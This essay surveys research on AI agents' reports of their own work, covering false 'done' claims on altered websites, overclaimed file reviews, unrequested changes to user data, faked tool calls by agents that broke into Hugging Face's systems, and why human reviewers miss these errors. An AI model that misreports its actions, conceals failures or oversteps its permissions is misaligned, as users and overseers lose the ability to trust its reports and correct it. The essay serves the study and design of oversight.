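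Leaving out the steps that had gone wrong worked better than including them, as one would expect if a record of mistakes misleads the model. But the improvement could also come from the shorter history being easier to read. Separating the two explanations would require correcting only the false sentences while keeping the history the same length. The averages also come from three runs that varied by one to two points.

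## Reports of actions that never happened and actions left out of reports

A user who wasn't watching a run has little evidence of what happened except the agent's final message, such as "Done. The kettle and the filters are ordered." The agent writes that message from its record of the run, which may contain a success it wrongly assumed many steps earlier. If the user then asks "Did you check the delivery date?", the agent normally answers from the same record, without opening the page again.

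An account can be false in several ways, and each leaves different evidence. The event log mentioned in the table's last column is a list of executed actions written by the software that runs the agent, not by the model.

| Problem | The agent reports | What happened | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action never issued | "I've emailed you the receipt" | The agent sent no email | Event log, "Sent" folder |
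| Action failed | "I've placed the order" | The agent clicked "Place order", but the shop declined the card | Order page |
| Check never made | "I confirmed the delivery date" | The agent never opened the delivery page | Event log |
| Action left out | "The kettle is ordered" | The agent also signed the user up for marketing calls | Event log, account settings |
| Action misdescribed | "I signed in with your saved login" | The agent opened the user's email and copied a one-time code | Event log |

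The first three are false completion claims, in which the agent reports completing a task or action that it didn't complete. Checking the website's final state reveals a failed order but not a misdescribed login, because the user is signed in either way.

### Websites that confirm an action and then drop it

The best evidence on failed actions comes from Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They built working copies of seven kinds of website, including a shop, a mailbox and a stockbroker, and had agents attempt 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once after a change that made the task harder. The user's request stayed the same, and a competent person could notice the change and work around it. A program compared the site's stored data before and after each run. A task passed only if the data included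 every required change and the protected data was unchanged, regardless of what the agent said.

One group of changes tests whether agents check their own work. When the agent clicks "Add to cart", the server discards the request but returns a normal success response, in some versions with a green "Saved" message. In one task, the agent has to put the cheapest electronics item in the cart, and the server discards the first two requests. If the agent trusts the response, it will report an item that isn't in the cart. It can avoid this by opening the cart, seeing that the item is missing, and trying again until the item is added.

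Six agents that read web pages as text failed 70% of 504 runs with forged responses. The failure rate ranged from 62% for the best agent to 94% for GPT-5.4-mini. The forgery did not cause all of these failures, because the same agents failed 28% to 67% of all tasks on the normal sites. But in a smaller test with three agents, the success rate fell steadily as the number of forged responses rose from zero to three.

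In one run, the user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to sell all shares of the worst-performing holding and put the proceeds into the best one. The site first returned errors, and the agent sensibly tried another order form. The site then returned forged responses that marked the orders as "pending". The agent's final message began "Successfully sold all 92 shares" and said that both orders had been placed. Yin and colleagues' program found no completed sale or purchase, and the run failed all eight of the program's checks. The program did find one order record in the account that the task hadn't called for.

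The agent could have truthfully reported that the site listed both orders as pending, since that information was on the page when it wrote its report. A forged "Saved" message is a better excuse, because the page misled the agent. But the agent could still have looked again, and its instructions told it to verify that the task was complete before sending the final message.

People had much less trouble with the altered sites than the agents did. On their first attempt at a subset of 140 tasks, people passed 76% on the normal sites and 66% on the altered ones. The agents' average pass rate over all 519 tasks fell by 22.9 percentage points.

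### Finished runs and false claims

Four of the six text-based agents ended 99% to 100% of their altered runs by declaring them finished, and depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Yin and colleagues count a run as declared finished based only on the action that ends it, so the failed runs can include some in which the agent used that action to send a message such as "I couldn't place the order". The failure figures are therefore not a rate of false completion claims. The agents also had a separate command for reporting that a task was impossible, which doesn't count as declaring a run finished.

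To find out what the agents believed, Yin and colleagues searched the last piece of reasoning in each run for words such as "saved", "submitted" or "sent". In 1,380 failed runs, a text-based agent declared itself finished although a required change was missing. The search found such a word in 1,134 of these (82%), so most of the agents probably thought they had succeeded. But the search would also count "the message was not sent", and it covers the agent's reasoning, not the message the user receives. Someone would have to read those messages to get an exact rate of false claims.

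A failed task can also produce a report that is mostly true. Claude Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value product among those with five stars, but the researchers had added several near-copies of it. The agent ordered one of the near-copies and reported the purchase, calling the product the highest-rated. It had placed the order, and a user who read the product's name in the report could have noticed the mistake. Only the claim about the rating was misleading. Counting this run as a failure makes sense for measuring ability, but it would exaggerate how often agents report actions that never happened.

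The tests also give little indication of how often an ordinary user receives a false report. Yin and colleagues chose changes that would cause agents to make mistakes, and forged responses appear in 16% of the altered runs, far more often than they would on real websites. Opus 4.7, one of the newer models in the study, was released in April 2026, and stronger models have been released since.

### What "done" is worth as evidence

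A report is useful evidence of success if the agent gives it more often after succeeding than after failing. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P("done" | success) ÷ P("done" | failure)

To update on the report, a user multiplies the odds of success by this ratio:

odds of success after "done" = odds of success before × LR

If an agent always declares itself done, its declaration has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the task succeeded. A reader who thought the task had an even chance of success should still think so after reading the declaration.

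The published figures for Opus 4.7 illustrate how to calculate the ratio. Of its 519 altered runs, about 164 succeeded and 355 failed. It declared about 337 runs finished, of which about 152 had succeeded and 185 had failed. That is 93% of its successes and 52% of its failures, a ratio of about 1.8.

The table gives the ratio for all nine agents, calculated from the rounded percentages that Yin and colleagues report. "Screenshots" marks agents that received only pictures of the page.

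| Agent | Runs that succeeded (%) | "Done" runs that succeeded (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 44.5 | 46 | about 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text | 42.6 | 43 | about 1 |
| GPT-5.4, text | 35.1 | 35 | about 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, text | 15.2 | 15 | about 1 |
| Opus 4.7, text | 31.6 | 45 | 1.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, text | 28.1 | 42 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 13.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
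| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 5.6 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Opus 4.7, screenshots | 15.8 | 35 | 2.9 |

For four of the agents, a report of "done" is almost no evidence that the task succeeded. The screenshot version of Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong in 66% of the runs it declared finished, compared with 54% for the text version. Yet the screenshot version's "done" is better evidence, because it raises the chance of success from 13% to 34%, while the text version's barely changes it. The share of false reports depends heavily on how good the agent is at the task, and the ratio separates that from what the report itself adds.

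An agent can have a higher ratio without being more honest. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were by far the slowest of the text-based agents, and runs had a time limit of between 10 and 20 minutes depending on the model. Yin and colleagues label 250 of the text-based agents' failed runs as abandoned. All of them came from these two models, and most ended without a completion action. An agent that is still working when time runs out can't make a false claim at the end. The screenshot agents often got stuck repeating one action, which also kept them from making a false claim. So the ratios above 1 probably come largely from runs that were cut short, and less from agents realising they had failed.

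When Opus 4.7 did not declare a run finished, the run had failed more than 90% of the time, so a user can still treat a missing declaration as evidence of failure.

These ratios are all far below what a user would want before relying on an agent's report about a bill or a deadline. Moving from an even chance to 95% confidence takes a ratio of 19. To reach that ratio, an agent that always said "done" after a success could say it after only about 5% of its failures.

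The weakness is hard to see on easy tasks. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and always says "done", 95% of its reports are true, but the user can't learn from them which tasks failed. The agent will still say "done" every time on harder tasks, where it fails more often.

The calculation considers only whether the agent reports "done", but a real message contains more detail. "Ordered, confirmation number 48213, delivery on Friday" should be better evidence than "Done", since an agent that never reached the confirmation page would have to make up the number. The ratio for such detailed messages would have to be measured separately, by counting how often agents give these details after failures.

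### Changes the user did not ask for

An accurate report can still leave something out. Yin and colleagues found 330 runs, about one in ten for the text-based agents, in which the agent made every change the user wanted but also altered data it should have left alone. In their example, an agent asked to mark five unread emails as read does so and reports it, but also changes the status of an email that had already been read.

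A user who checked the five emails would find the report correct. To find the extra change, they would have to look at messages the report didn't mention. Omissions are harder to catch than false claims because a user can check a false claim by looking at what it describes.

In each of the 330 runs, a complete report would have mentioned the extra change. The scoring program didn't check whether the final message did, so 330 is not a count of omissions. Such changes made up 40% of the classified failures on the copy of the stockbroker's site, where an unmentioned order could cost the user money.

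During a private test in San Francisco, Spear Street Technology's personal assistant Instinct sent emails without its users' consent and kept accessing inboxes after they had revoked permission, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026). Whether Instinct also misreported these actions depends on what it told the testers. The case shows why an agent's report should cover what it accessed as well as what it changed, because an unauthorized email leaves a copy in the "Sent" folder, but reading an inbox may leave nothing its owner would notice.

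### Checks that coding agents claim to have made

An agent's claim to have checked something is hard to verify when the agent works through a screen, because it may scroll past a paragraph without reading it. These claims are easier to test in coding agents, which read files through commands, so the record shows which text reached the model.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file reviews such as checking a payment service before release or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. They asked each agent to describe how it had scoped its review. Each model could process all the files for a review at once, and nothing prevented the agent from opening every file.

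The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. The standard was lenient, since a single line unique to a file was enough for it to count as opened. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the list of unopened files with the agent's final reply and any report it had saved. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted the gap in 19.6%.

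Models differ in which of these they do, as four of the twelve show:

| Coding agent, incomplete runs only | Admitted the gap (%) | Left it out (%) | Claimed a complete review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 24.4 | 65.9 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.8 | 56.1 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 3.8 | 39.7 | 56.4 |

Grok 4.6 made explicit false claims far less often than the other three. But when omissions are counted too, it misled the reader in 76% of incomplete runs, more often than Opus 5 did.

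These figures also limit how strong the evidence from an explicit claim can be. Smyth and colleagues don't count how often agents that opened every file said so, but the share can't exceed 100%. Across all twelve models, the likelihood ratio of "I reviewed every file" is therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.528, or 1.9. The maximum is 1.7 for Opus 5 and about 10 for Grok 4.6, so the claim could be fairly good evidence when Grok makes it.

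The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

Smyth and colleagues picked large, tangled collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't describe coding agents in general, let alone agents that work on screens. A browser agent could do much the same thing, though. If a user asked for the cheapest of forty hotels, the agent might open twelve pages and write that it had compared all forty. The event log would list only the twelve pages, but the agent's recommendation would look plausible.

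### What users and developers have noticed

People who hand work to agents often complain that the agents misreport what they did. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They sorted 6,623 such cases into 23 categories. The fourth largest, which they call execution misrepresentation, contains 679 cases (10.3%) of agents reporting actions they never took. In one example, an agent reported updating 15 files but had updated none of them.

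Most of the posts come from communities about coding or running models at home, so they provide little evidence about screen agents. They also can't show how common the problem is, because people post about what annoyed them and can post about a false report only if they found out it was false. Mittal and colleagues' own survey of 73 experienced users also suggests that serious failures may go unnoticed. Across the 23 categories, participants tended to expect the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice, and execution misrepresentation was among those they considered both serious and hard to notice.

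The companies that build the models also test for the problem. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores false completion claims in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe each model's tests and risks. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. This matters for any product built like Magentic-UI, where one agent clicks and another writes the final report. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. The developers recognise false reports as a defect in current models, but a score from a coding test can't be applied to browser use without testing again there.

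### Error, reward or concealment

The simplest explanation for a false report is that the agent is mistaken. An agent can make this mistake simply by trusting a misleading page without checking it again, and this explanation fits most of what Yin and colleagues describe. Their text-based agents also had limited memory. When the record of a run grew too long, the software replaced the oldest steps with a short summary, so an agent may write about its first actions without a direct record of them.

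Simple error explains the file reviews less well, because nothing on the page indicated that an unopened file had been opened. Still, an agent may lose track of forty file names without any motive to mislead, since it is harder to notice that something is missing from a long record than to find something that is there. Forgetfulness alone, though, should also make agents forget completed work and sometimes report a finished task as unfinished. The four agents that declared nearly every run finished almost never failed to report "done" after a success. This pattern suggests a bias toward reporting success, but the bias could come from a record full of statements about what each step was going to achieve.

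Training could produce such a bias. Suppose an agent hasn't finished a task and can either claim success or admit the failure. A grader that reads only the final report accepts a false claim with probability m and gives it a reward of 1. An honest admission earns h. On average, the false claim earns more whenever

m > h

If an agent gets no reward for admitting that it didn't do something, a grader that is fooled even occasionally will, on average, reward false claims more than honest admissions. Developers often give one reward for a whole run, which can reinforce a false report just as rewards based only on actions can reinforce a false thought.

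Smyth and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but didn't test it. They cite OpenAI's account of its o3 model, which attributes the model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. To fix this, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admissions of failure, which raises h. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. The explanation could still be right, because the file reviews were tedious rather than impossible, and a model may learn to admit that a tool is broken without learning to admit that it skipped some files.

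The bias could also arise without any false report fooling a grader. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, then doing the work and saying it was done earned the same rewards, and the agent might have learned either. The difference would appear only later, on longer tasks. The developer's training records could show which explanation is right. Many false reports with high rewards would mean the grader was fooled, while almost none would mean the tasks were too easy to teach the difference.

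Concealment is a stronger claim, because it means the agent registered the failure and reported success anyway. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments by Guo and colleagues in which agents faced broken tools or missing files, hid the obstacle and reported success. They also cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Some of those agents expected an automated scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Current agents can therefore falsify accounts of their actions when they expect those accounts to be checked. But those agents were taking a hacking test, which is very different from a shopping task, where an agent could falsely report "your order is placed" without concealing anything.

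Training and concealment aren't rivals in the way that error and concealment are. A rewarded habit of claiming success might work without the agent ever registering the failure, or it might teach the agent to hide failures it has registered. Several experiments could help tell what is going on in a given agent:

- Show the agent the real state of the cart immediately before it writes the report. If false claims mostly disappear, the agent was mistaken. If they continue, error is no longer enough.
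- Tell the agent in some runs that a program will compare its report with the website. An honest mistake shouldn't depend much on who reads the report, whereas deliberate concealment should become rarer or better hidden. The warning might also make the agent check more carefully, so the experimenter would have to count its checks as well.
- Train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the report and one with a grader that also inspects the website. If the first copy makes more false claims on new tasks, the reward is at least part of the cause.
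- Look for runs in which the reasoning notes a failure and the report then claims success. A few clear cases would show that the agent had the information, although their absence would prove little, since reasoning text can itself be incomplete.

The first of these takes few enough resources that any developer could run it. It would be useful whatever the cause, because an agent that has just seen an empty cart should be less likely to report that the cart is full.

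## Why people who read the commentary stop checking the screen

Looking at the browser can reveal many of the errors described so far, but people often read only the agent's text. In the first of three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the task was to have Magentic-UI put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart. The participant who believed the agent's text about three food items, when the cart contained only two, had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. Magentic-UI shows the live browser in a panel beside the text, so the participant could have found the error with a glance or a few clicks.

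### Errors that people let through

The twelve participants worked at a large technology firm and were familiar with AI agents, but had never used Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at the same time, so no run had their full attention. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in the cart | 9 | 1 |
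| Save all of a cooking site's tuna appetizers to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Participants could correct the agent and try again, so a wrong result usually means the agent made a mistake and the person missed it or couldn't fix it. In the recipe task, the agent typically failed to scroll down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was on the screen. In the aquarium task, it often couldn't find the youth ticket price and used an estimate instead. This happened to six participants, and the three who noticed still didn't get the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

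Only the pizza order clearly involves a false statement about an action. The other cases involve incomplete searches and unstated assumptions, which are closer to omissions. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often people believe false commentary, but it shows how easily they miss errors when the text looks complete.

One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and remarked that this defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway. Several others had doubts about how the agent was working but didn't look into them.

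### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants found Magentic-UI's text long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a run after doing something else. For their next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three shorter summaries:

- The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation summary is a short text that justifies the answer, with links to screenshots.
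- The specification lists what the answer has to satisfy, with a tick beside each requirement the agent met, and the assumptions the agent made.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answer was correct in finished runs. The tasks were questions such as which gyms are within five miles of a certain museum. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one.

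| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly (%) | Right answers judged correctly (%) | Average time per answer (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39 | 92 | 6.5 |
| Citation | 52 | 83 | 6.5 |
| Specification | 65 | 100 | 8.7 |

People were worst at judging wrong answers with the flowchart, which gives the most detail about the agent's process, and best with the specification, which gives the most detail about the outcome. They also took longest with the specification. However, the percentages represent only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, and each design had its own questions, so the flowchart's may have been harder. "Insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgment for some questions but not others.

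In a study where people knew that their only job was to check, they still accepted or misjudged about a third of the wrong answers, even with the best design.

### Faster checking, same number of missed errors

The last study tested a new interface built around the specification. It kept Magentic-UI's full text and screenshots, added highlights, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the browser freely.

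Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. Readers can use their averages to work out the number of judgments of each kind and see where the small gain came from.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
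| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface didn't help participants catch more errors; they only rejected two fewer right answers. In both conditions, participants were about twice as likely to say "yes" to a right answer as to a wrong one, so their "yes" was hardly better evidence than a "done" from the more informative agents in the previous section.

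The confidence scores are more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful sign of error. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

These numbers are small, and the confidence intervals are wide. The increase in confidence when people accepted wrong answers was 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The interval for the time saved includes zero. Participants could also look up the answers themselves, and many did, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

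In both studies, the researchers made the ticks and highlights by hand and based them on the agent's text, even where it was false. A requirement got a green tick if the text claimed that the agent had met it. This makes the test realistic, because an automatic summary built from the same text would repeat the same errors, but the studies can't show how people would do with accurate ticks. All three studies used one agent and employees of a large technology firm, and the last two used only questions with a right answer. A cart with a missing item might be easier to judge than the career history of a company's directors.

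### A sensible plan taken as proof

When participants in the second study explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they most often cited the agent's process. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another said they could have followed a similar process themselves.

This reasoning is partly sound, since a bad plan is a good reason to reject an answer, and participants did find some errors that way. But a good plan is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose an agent's plan is right 95% of the time, and the agent has a 98% chance of carrying out each of its 20 steps correctly. If one wrong step spoils the result, the task succeeds 63% of the time. For a reader who is certain the plan is right, the chance of success rises to only 67%, because most of the risk is in the execution.

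Commentary on single steps has the same weakness. "Clicking Add to cart" is what a competent agent should do next, and it reads the same whether the click hits the button, misses it or has no effect. People who check only the commentary are therefore least likely to notice execution gaps.

Evidence can also persuade people who don't examine it. Participants accepted wrong answers because the interface showed support for every criterion they could think of. When a claim came with several screenshots, some people didn't open all of them. In the last study, most participants checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

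### The cost of comparing text with screenshots

Checking a sentence against the screen means finding the right screenshot, locating the relevant detail and remembering what the sentence claimed. The effort adds up quickly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer on supervising agents, describes a run of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading the log at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, not including time spent opening web pages.

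Before each review in the second Magentic-UI study, participants estimated how long the task would take by hand. Their average estimates for the three designs were 7.1 to 7.7 minutes. The reviews took 6.5 to 8.7 minutes, including the time participants spent thinking aloud and writing down their answers. Checking the agent therefore took roughly as long as participants expected to spend doing the whole task by hand. The comparison is rough because the highest estimate they could give was "10+", but it explains why several participants in the last study said they wouldn't make this effort in everyday life.

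Delay makes checking even harder. Most participants in the first study wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, mainly because it was slow. One of them said that if they didn't check immediately, it was hard to go back. When the user returns, the live browser shows only the last page, so they have to reconstruct the rest from text and stored screenshots.

Watching the agent throughout avoids that problem but loses most of the time the agent was supposed to save. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 221 Reddit posts and 14 interviews, in which users reported that agents bought the wrong items or quantities. Many users dealt with such errors by supervising the agent directly. This took considerable effort, and frequent confirmation requests disrupted their work.

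### A long run of true sentences

If 2% of an agent's sentences are false, independently of one another, a reader will see an average of 49 true sentences before the first false one. Until then, every check of the screen confirms the commentary and seems like a waste of time.

Researchers described this problem long before language models. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work, starting with Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. Later studies found that people can become complacent and monitor a system less because it usually works. They can also fall "out of the loop" and lose track of the system's state. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to defer to a system's recommendation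 instead of looking for other information.

A user who has read only the commentary for ten minutes, without looking at the shop's pages, may not know what the cart should contain by now, and so may miss an error even when glancing at it. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because users become complacent more easily and failures are harder to notice.

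The twelve regular users of generative AI whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed all said they came to check its work less. One had examined the work at first, then stopped after deciding that the system was doing a good job. Another said they hardly looked at what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". Even people who kept responding to the agent weren't necessarily paying attention, because they could answer "yes" or "fix this" without thinking about the content. Some had reduced their checking on purpose, while others realised it only afterwards, in one case when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

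Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, contained a silent defect that passed the available checks, or contained a defect that made the checks visibly fail. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects because they ran only generic tests or misread the evidence, yet they felt highly confident.

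Programming differs from watching a browser, but the contrast between visible and silent failures suggests why false commentary is so harmful. A failed click might leave a red message on the page, which would prompt a user to look closer. If the agent then writes "The kettle is in the cart", a person who reads only the commentary won't see that message and will have no sign that the click failed.

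### Text that can't check the action

The agent that clicks also writes the confirmation, so the commentary isn't an independent check, though a reader may feel that it is. If two independent sources each fail to report a missing item 5% of the time, both will miss it only 0.25% of the time. If the second source just repeats the first, both will miss it 5% of the time, so the second reassures the reader without catching any more errors.

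The same model usually chooses an agent's actions and describes them, so if it mistakes the wish-list button for the cart button, it can click the wrong one and falsely report success. The caption, the summary and the final report may then agree only because they all come from the same misreading of a screenshot.

A pilot who doubts an autopilot can check the altimeter, which measures altitude. Commentary is more like an altitude calculated from the autopilot's commands. It is accurate as long as the aircraft responds as expected, but gives no warning when the aircraft doesn't.

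In the last Magentic-UI study, the researchers copied the green ticks from the agent's own account, but the ticks looked like the results of a separate inspection. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the ticks may have contributed to participants' misplaced confidence. One participant was suspicious of them because the system seemed "100% confident" about every requirement.

A wrong click doesn't always lead to wrong commentary. When an agent means to click one button and hits another, its next screenshot may show the mistake, and the agent can correct itself. But a user who reads only the commentary can't tell whether the agent checked the new screenshot or simply repeated what it had intended to do.

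### When a check is worth its cost

Most of the people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed didn't trust AI indiscriminately. They checked more when the task was important and less when they were in a hurry. This is reasonable as long as they judge the risk correctly. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that something has gone wrong, d the probability that the check finds it, L the loss that finding it would prevent, and c the cost of the check.

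Suppose an agent orders household goods for a user who values their time at $30 an hour, and a wrong order costs the user $20 in postage and trouble. Opening the cart before the agent pays takes 30 seconds, or $0.25, and reveals 90% of errors. Reading the whole run takes six minutes, or $3, and reveals 54% of errors, the rate at which people rejected wrong answers in the last Magentic-UI study.

| Check | Cost | Errors found | Worth making if errors occur in more than |
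|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cart | $0.25 | 90% | 1.4% of orders |
| Read the whole run | $3.00 | 54% | 28% of orders |

For an agent that gets 5% of orders wrong, opening the cart is worthwhile because it costs $0.25 per order and prevents an average of $0.90 in losses. Reading the whole run would be a waste of time. Someone who stops reading the commentary in detail may therefore be making a sensible choice, provided that they look at the cart instead.

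Suppose the user believes that the agent gets only 1% of orders wrong. Opening the cart then appears to save just $0.18, which is less than it costs, so the user stops checking. This leaves them $0.65 worse off per order, or $65 over a hundred orders.

A user can easily form an estimate that low from experience. If they discover only one in five wrong orders without checking, a true error rate of 5% looks like 1%. Once they stop opening the cart, they miss the other errors and never correct the estimate. False commentary makes this worse, because the user counts each false "The kettle is in the cart" they don't notice as another success.

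Checking every order for a while is a slow way to solve the problem. If the agent gets 5% of orders wrong and a check finds 90% of errors, there is about a 40% chance that 20 checks in a row will find nothing. The user would need about 240 checks without finding an error to be 95% confident that errors are too rare to justify opening the cart. Few people will do that many checks. It takes less effort to keep checking some orders at random, so that the user's estimate of the error rate can still go up.

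Whether a check is worthwhile depends as much on the possible loss as on the error rate. For a nonrefundable $2,000 flight, it would be worth spending $0.25 to open the booking summary even if the agent made a mistake in only one booking in 7,000. A user who learned to trust an agent by buying kettles and then lets it book flights without checking is accepting an error rate that made sense for kettles but is too high for flights.

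The new Magentic-UI interface made checking easier, which should encourage people to check. But if higher confidence after a missed error makes people think errors are rarer than they are, they may check less the next time. Each participant used the interface for less than an hour, so the study couldn't test which effect would be stronger.

### Seeing a risky action without recognising it

A user who looks at the right moment still has to recognise that something is wrong. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies for supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how much they involved the person while the agent ran.

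The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often participants encountered problematic actions than whether they could correct the ones they saw. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants using those strategies were not correspondingly better at intervening successfully when a problematic action became visible. No strategy was best on every subjective measure.

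In interviews and observations, whether people intervened seemed to depend on the controls they had, but also on whether a risky moment appeared to require their judgment. Passi and Singh similarly argue that pause buttons don't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

The experiment compared whole strategies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of true or false commentary, but it gives a reason to doubt that keeping a person involved will catch many false statements. "Clicking Continue" looks equally routine whether the button opens the next page or accepts a paid subscription, so a user who reads that line in time to stop the agent has no reason to do so.

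It also suggests that agreeing on a plan helps mainly by preventing errors. If the user has already specified a blue kettle with no extras, the agent has fewer chances to choose badly. But the plan doesn't show whether the agent carried it out, and a user who helped write it may be especially likely to find the steps sensible.

### When explanations do help people check

Explaining an agent's work does not always make people more gullible. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. An explanation can then reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy enough, by lowering c in the formula above.

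Parts of the Magentic-UI studies fit this account. Participants liked the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. A line such as "Assumes the family does not live in Washington" gives the user a specific assumption to check, and the user already knows the answer. One participant said the highlights helped them notice a detail they might otherwise have missed on a crowded screenshot. Participants in the last study also found errors faster, although that result is uncertain.

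A researcher in a computational biology lab showed Passi and Singh an even easier check. An agent had to work out from video data when a fruit fly's legs were on the ground. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the researcher plotted the positions of both front legs over two seconds. If the lines didn't rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong earlier. The researcher could see this at a glance, without relying on anything the agent had written.

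Even this plot couldn't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The lines still alternate, so the plot looks right. An easy check helps people find the errors it was designed to reveal, but it can also reassure them that there are no others.

Whether an explanation helps or harms seems to depend on whether the reader can check it against the screen. "The cart now shows one item, $34.90" gives the user a number to compare with the page, whereas "I added the kettle, set the quantity to one and confirmed the total" has to be taken on trust. Placing the explanation beside the action also helps, because a user who reads "Add to cart" next to the pointer is already looking at the button. Cheng and colleagues include the on-screen location of an action among the things an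 agent can make visible, and one Magentic-UI participant asked for a short description of the current action next to the pointer.

### When the commentary is the main channel

Blind people can't follow advice to look at the screen. They typically use a screen reader, a program that speaks the contents of an interface or sends them to a braille display. The screen reader presents the contents in sequence, and the user navigates mostly by keyboard. A blind user can check a shopping cart this way, but may have to move through menus and headings to reach a total that a sighted user would find at a glance.

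Suppose checking the cart takes a screen-reader user two minutes instead of 30 seconds, so that each check costs $1. With the same $20 loss, checking is worthwhile only if more than 5.6% of orders are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the user does better to skip the check and accept an average loss of $1 per order. The sighted user pays $0.25 for the check and loses an average of $0.10 to errors it misses, for a total of $0.35. The same agent with the same commentary would therefore cost the screen-reader user nearly three times as much, even if both users acted rationally.

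In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied how blind people use computer-use agents in daily life. Many agents are designed for users who can watch screenshots and pointer movements, so the researchers built OLLA, an interface that works with a screen reader. It gives audio feedback after each action and again when the model decides the task is complete. Over three weeks, eight blind participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, including Word and Excel.

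Using GPT-5, OLLA completed 52.5% of the commands. It partly completed another 34.3%, finishing an average of 68% of the required steps in those runs. In such a run, the feedback after each action could be true even though the final result was wrong. When participants asked for Arial at size 14, the agent sometimes changed the font but not the size. When asked to save a file as a PDF, it opened the export option and selected PDF but never clicked the final Save button. A sighted user might notice the missing file or the small letters in passing, but a screen-reader user would have to check for them deliberately.

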